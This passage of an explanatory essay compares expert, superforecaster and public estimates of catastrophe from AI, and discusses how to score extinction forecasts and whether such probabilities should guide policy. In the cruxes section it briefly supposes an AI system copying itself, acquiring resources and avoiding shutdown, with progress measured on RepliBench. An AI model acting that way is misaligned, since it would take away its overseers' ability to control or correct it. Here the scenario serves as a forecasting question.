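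Since the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, they may have underestimated its danger too. Hadshar gives figures from a later survey, which asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate was still lower than the experts' estimate without the assumption, so most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do.

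### Newer surveys and panels

In late 2023, the largest survey of its kind asked 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences about the risks of AI. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some of the researchers were asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups, must have affected the answers. AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting.

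The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its 2026 questions compare AI with earlier inventions on a scale of importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance that it will be at level 9 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10.

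The experts therefore considered electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, the most likely single level, but they gave the two levels above it just as much probability combined. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale measures only how much a technology matters, so a high number could mean either great benefits or a catastrophe.

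Another round, held in May and June 2026, asked about danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these chances that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
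| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts attributed about 30% of the danger of such catastrophes this century to AI if its progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. For them, AI stands out from other dangers only if it becomes much more capable. They largely agreed on one reason: faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

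The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast was 2% by 2050 when the institute did not specify the speed of progress. The AI experts asked in 2022 had said 5%. The lower number seems surprising because AI had advanced faster than expected in between, but the two groups contained different people, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried.

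Definitions can make an even larger difference. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 experts in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, whereas the institute's panel gave a chance of only 0.3%. But the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, so someone could consistently accept both numbers.

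The public rated an AI disaster less likely than experts did, which counts against the view that fear of AI is a popular panic. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public said 35%, experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. Yet the public was also less hopeful about AI, with only 42% expecting it to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

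### What would change each side's mind

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute held a longer discussion with fewer people. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. They read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute published the results in 2024.

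| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Persuasion explained little of the small change in estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI had started to get attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

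Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

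The groups based their forecasts on different precedents. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

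The institute also asked for cruxes, meaning developments observable by 2030 that would change a participant's estimate. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers were making progress in controlling AI, though a long war between major powers would also have changed its estimate. The sceptics' best cruxes were mostly about new lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power and did harm.

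One crux mattered to both groups. They considered whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but if it did, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Their present estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe in each case:

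0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%.

If the evaluator finds nothing, the sceptics' estimate falls only from 0.1% to 0.091%. They expected to learn little from the test because they were nearly sure of its result.

Even the sceptics agreed that self-replication combined with autonomy would be a reason to worry more. Their 1% estimate now looks low, given how quickly models have improved on the component tasks in RepliBench. But the condition is strict, and also vague. A commenter asked whether an AI system would meet it by running copies of itself with several cloud companies, paying them in various ways, or whether it would have to break into secure private computers, which is much harder.

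The institute calculated that the best crux would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The participants therefore expected to disagree almost as much in 2030 as they did in 2023.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasters normally earn their reputations on many questions. If somebody gives a 3% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about 30 should happen, and if only four do, the forecasts were too high. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because there is only one humanity.

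The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose an expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 3% and a superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If humanity went extinct, the expert's forecast would have been closer, but no one would be alive to score it. If humanity survives, the expert scores 0.03², or 0.0009, and the superforecaster scores about 0.00001, which is better by less than a thousandth of a point.

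Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The expert puts the probability of survival at 97% and the superforecaster puts it at 99.62%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. It would take about 112 independent cases of survival to favour the superforecaster's estimate by 20 to 1.

The tournament's organisers tried to address the problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. People who did this well gave lower chances of catastrophe. Among AI experts, the median probability given for extinction from AI was 3% overall, but 0.24% among the fifth who were best at these predictions. That fifth was only five people, however, and someone can be good at predicting other people's opinions even when those opinions are wrong.

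Alexander noticed that the two groups mostly agreed about risks with a historical record, such as climate change and ordinary epidemics. They disagreed more about events that had never happened. This suggests that their estimates for AI depend heavily on what each person already believed, though it doesn't show whose beliefs were better.

More skilled forecasters would not remove the difficulty, because a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, for people and AI systems alike. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, they did much worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", which are the ones governments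 most need answered.

### Probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these numbers. They made the argument in 2024 and published it again in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer estimates the chance of a car crash, or from a tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which nobody has been able to test on events of this kind.

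Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think people forget to ask when the probability is about AI, because most published probabilities do come from a sound method. They add that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation that rests on more than a controversial guess. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel.

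An experiment by the institute supports their doubts. When it asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as "1 in so many" instead of as a percentage, their answers were roughly a million times lower. An employee thought the wording would sway experts and superforecasters less, but the institute had not tested this when it published the results. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

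The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, but hiding it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen. A minister who decides whether to make safety tests compulsory, for example, is judging whether they would prevent enough harm to be worth their cost. Karger argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that debates about AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and that stating a number lets others see and dispute that assumption.

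Officials can't avoid judging, but that doesn't make anyone's probability estimate accurate. Sunstein argued about Knightian uncertainty that a choice can imply a probability that has no basis. The estimates are most useful for showing where people disagree, and least useful when someone treats a survey median as a measurement.

Officials can also check whether the disagreement affects their decision. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the danger, and take Posner's minimum of $600 trillion as the loss. On the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12%, the precaution is worth up to 0.0012 × 0.1 × $600 trillion, or $72 billion. On the worried group's 20%, it is worth up to $12 trillion. Both groups should then support a $10 billion programme, but they would disagree about a $1 trillion one. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another wrote that a 1% chance of most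 of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The assumption that a precaution would remove a tenth of the danger is a guess. The experts in the MIT study expected cost-effective measures to reduce all 24 risks, but still gave five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.
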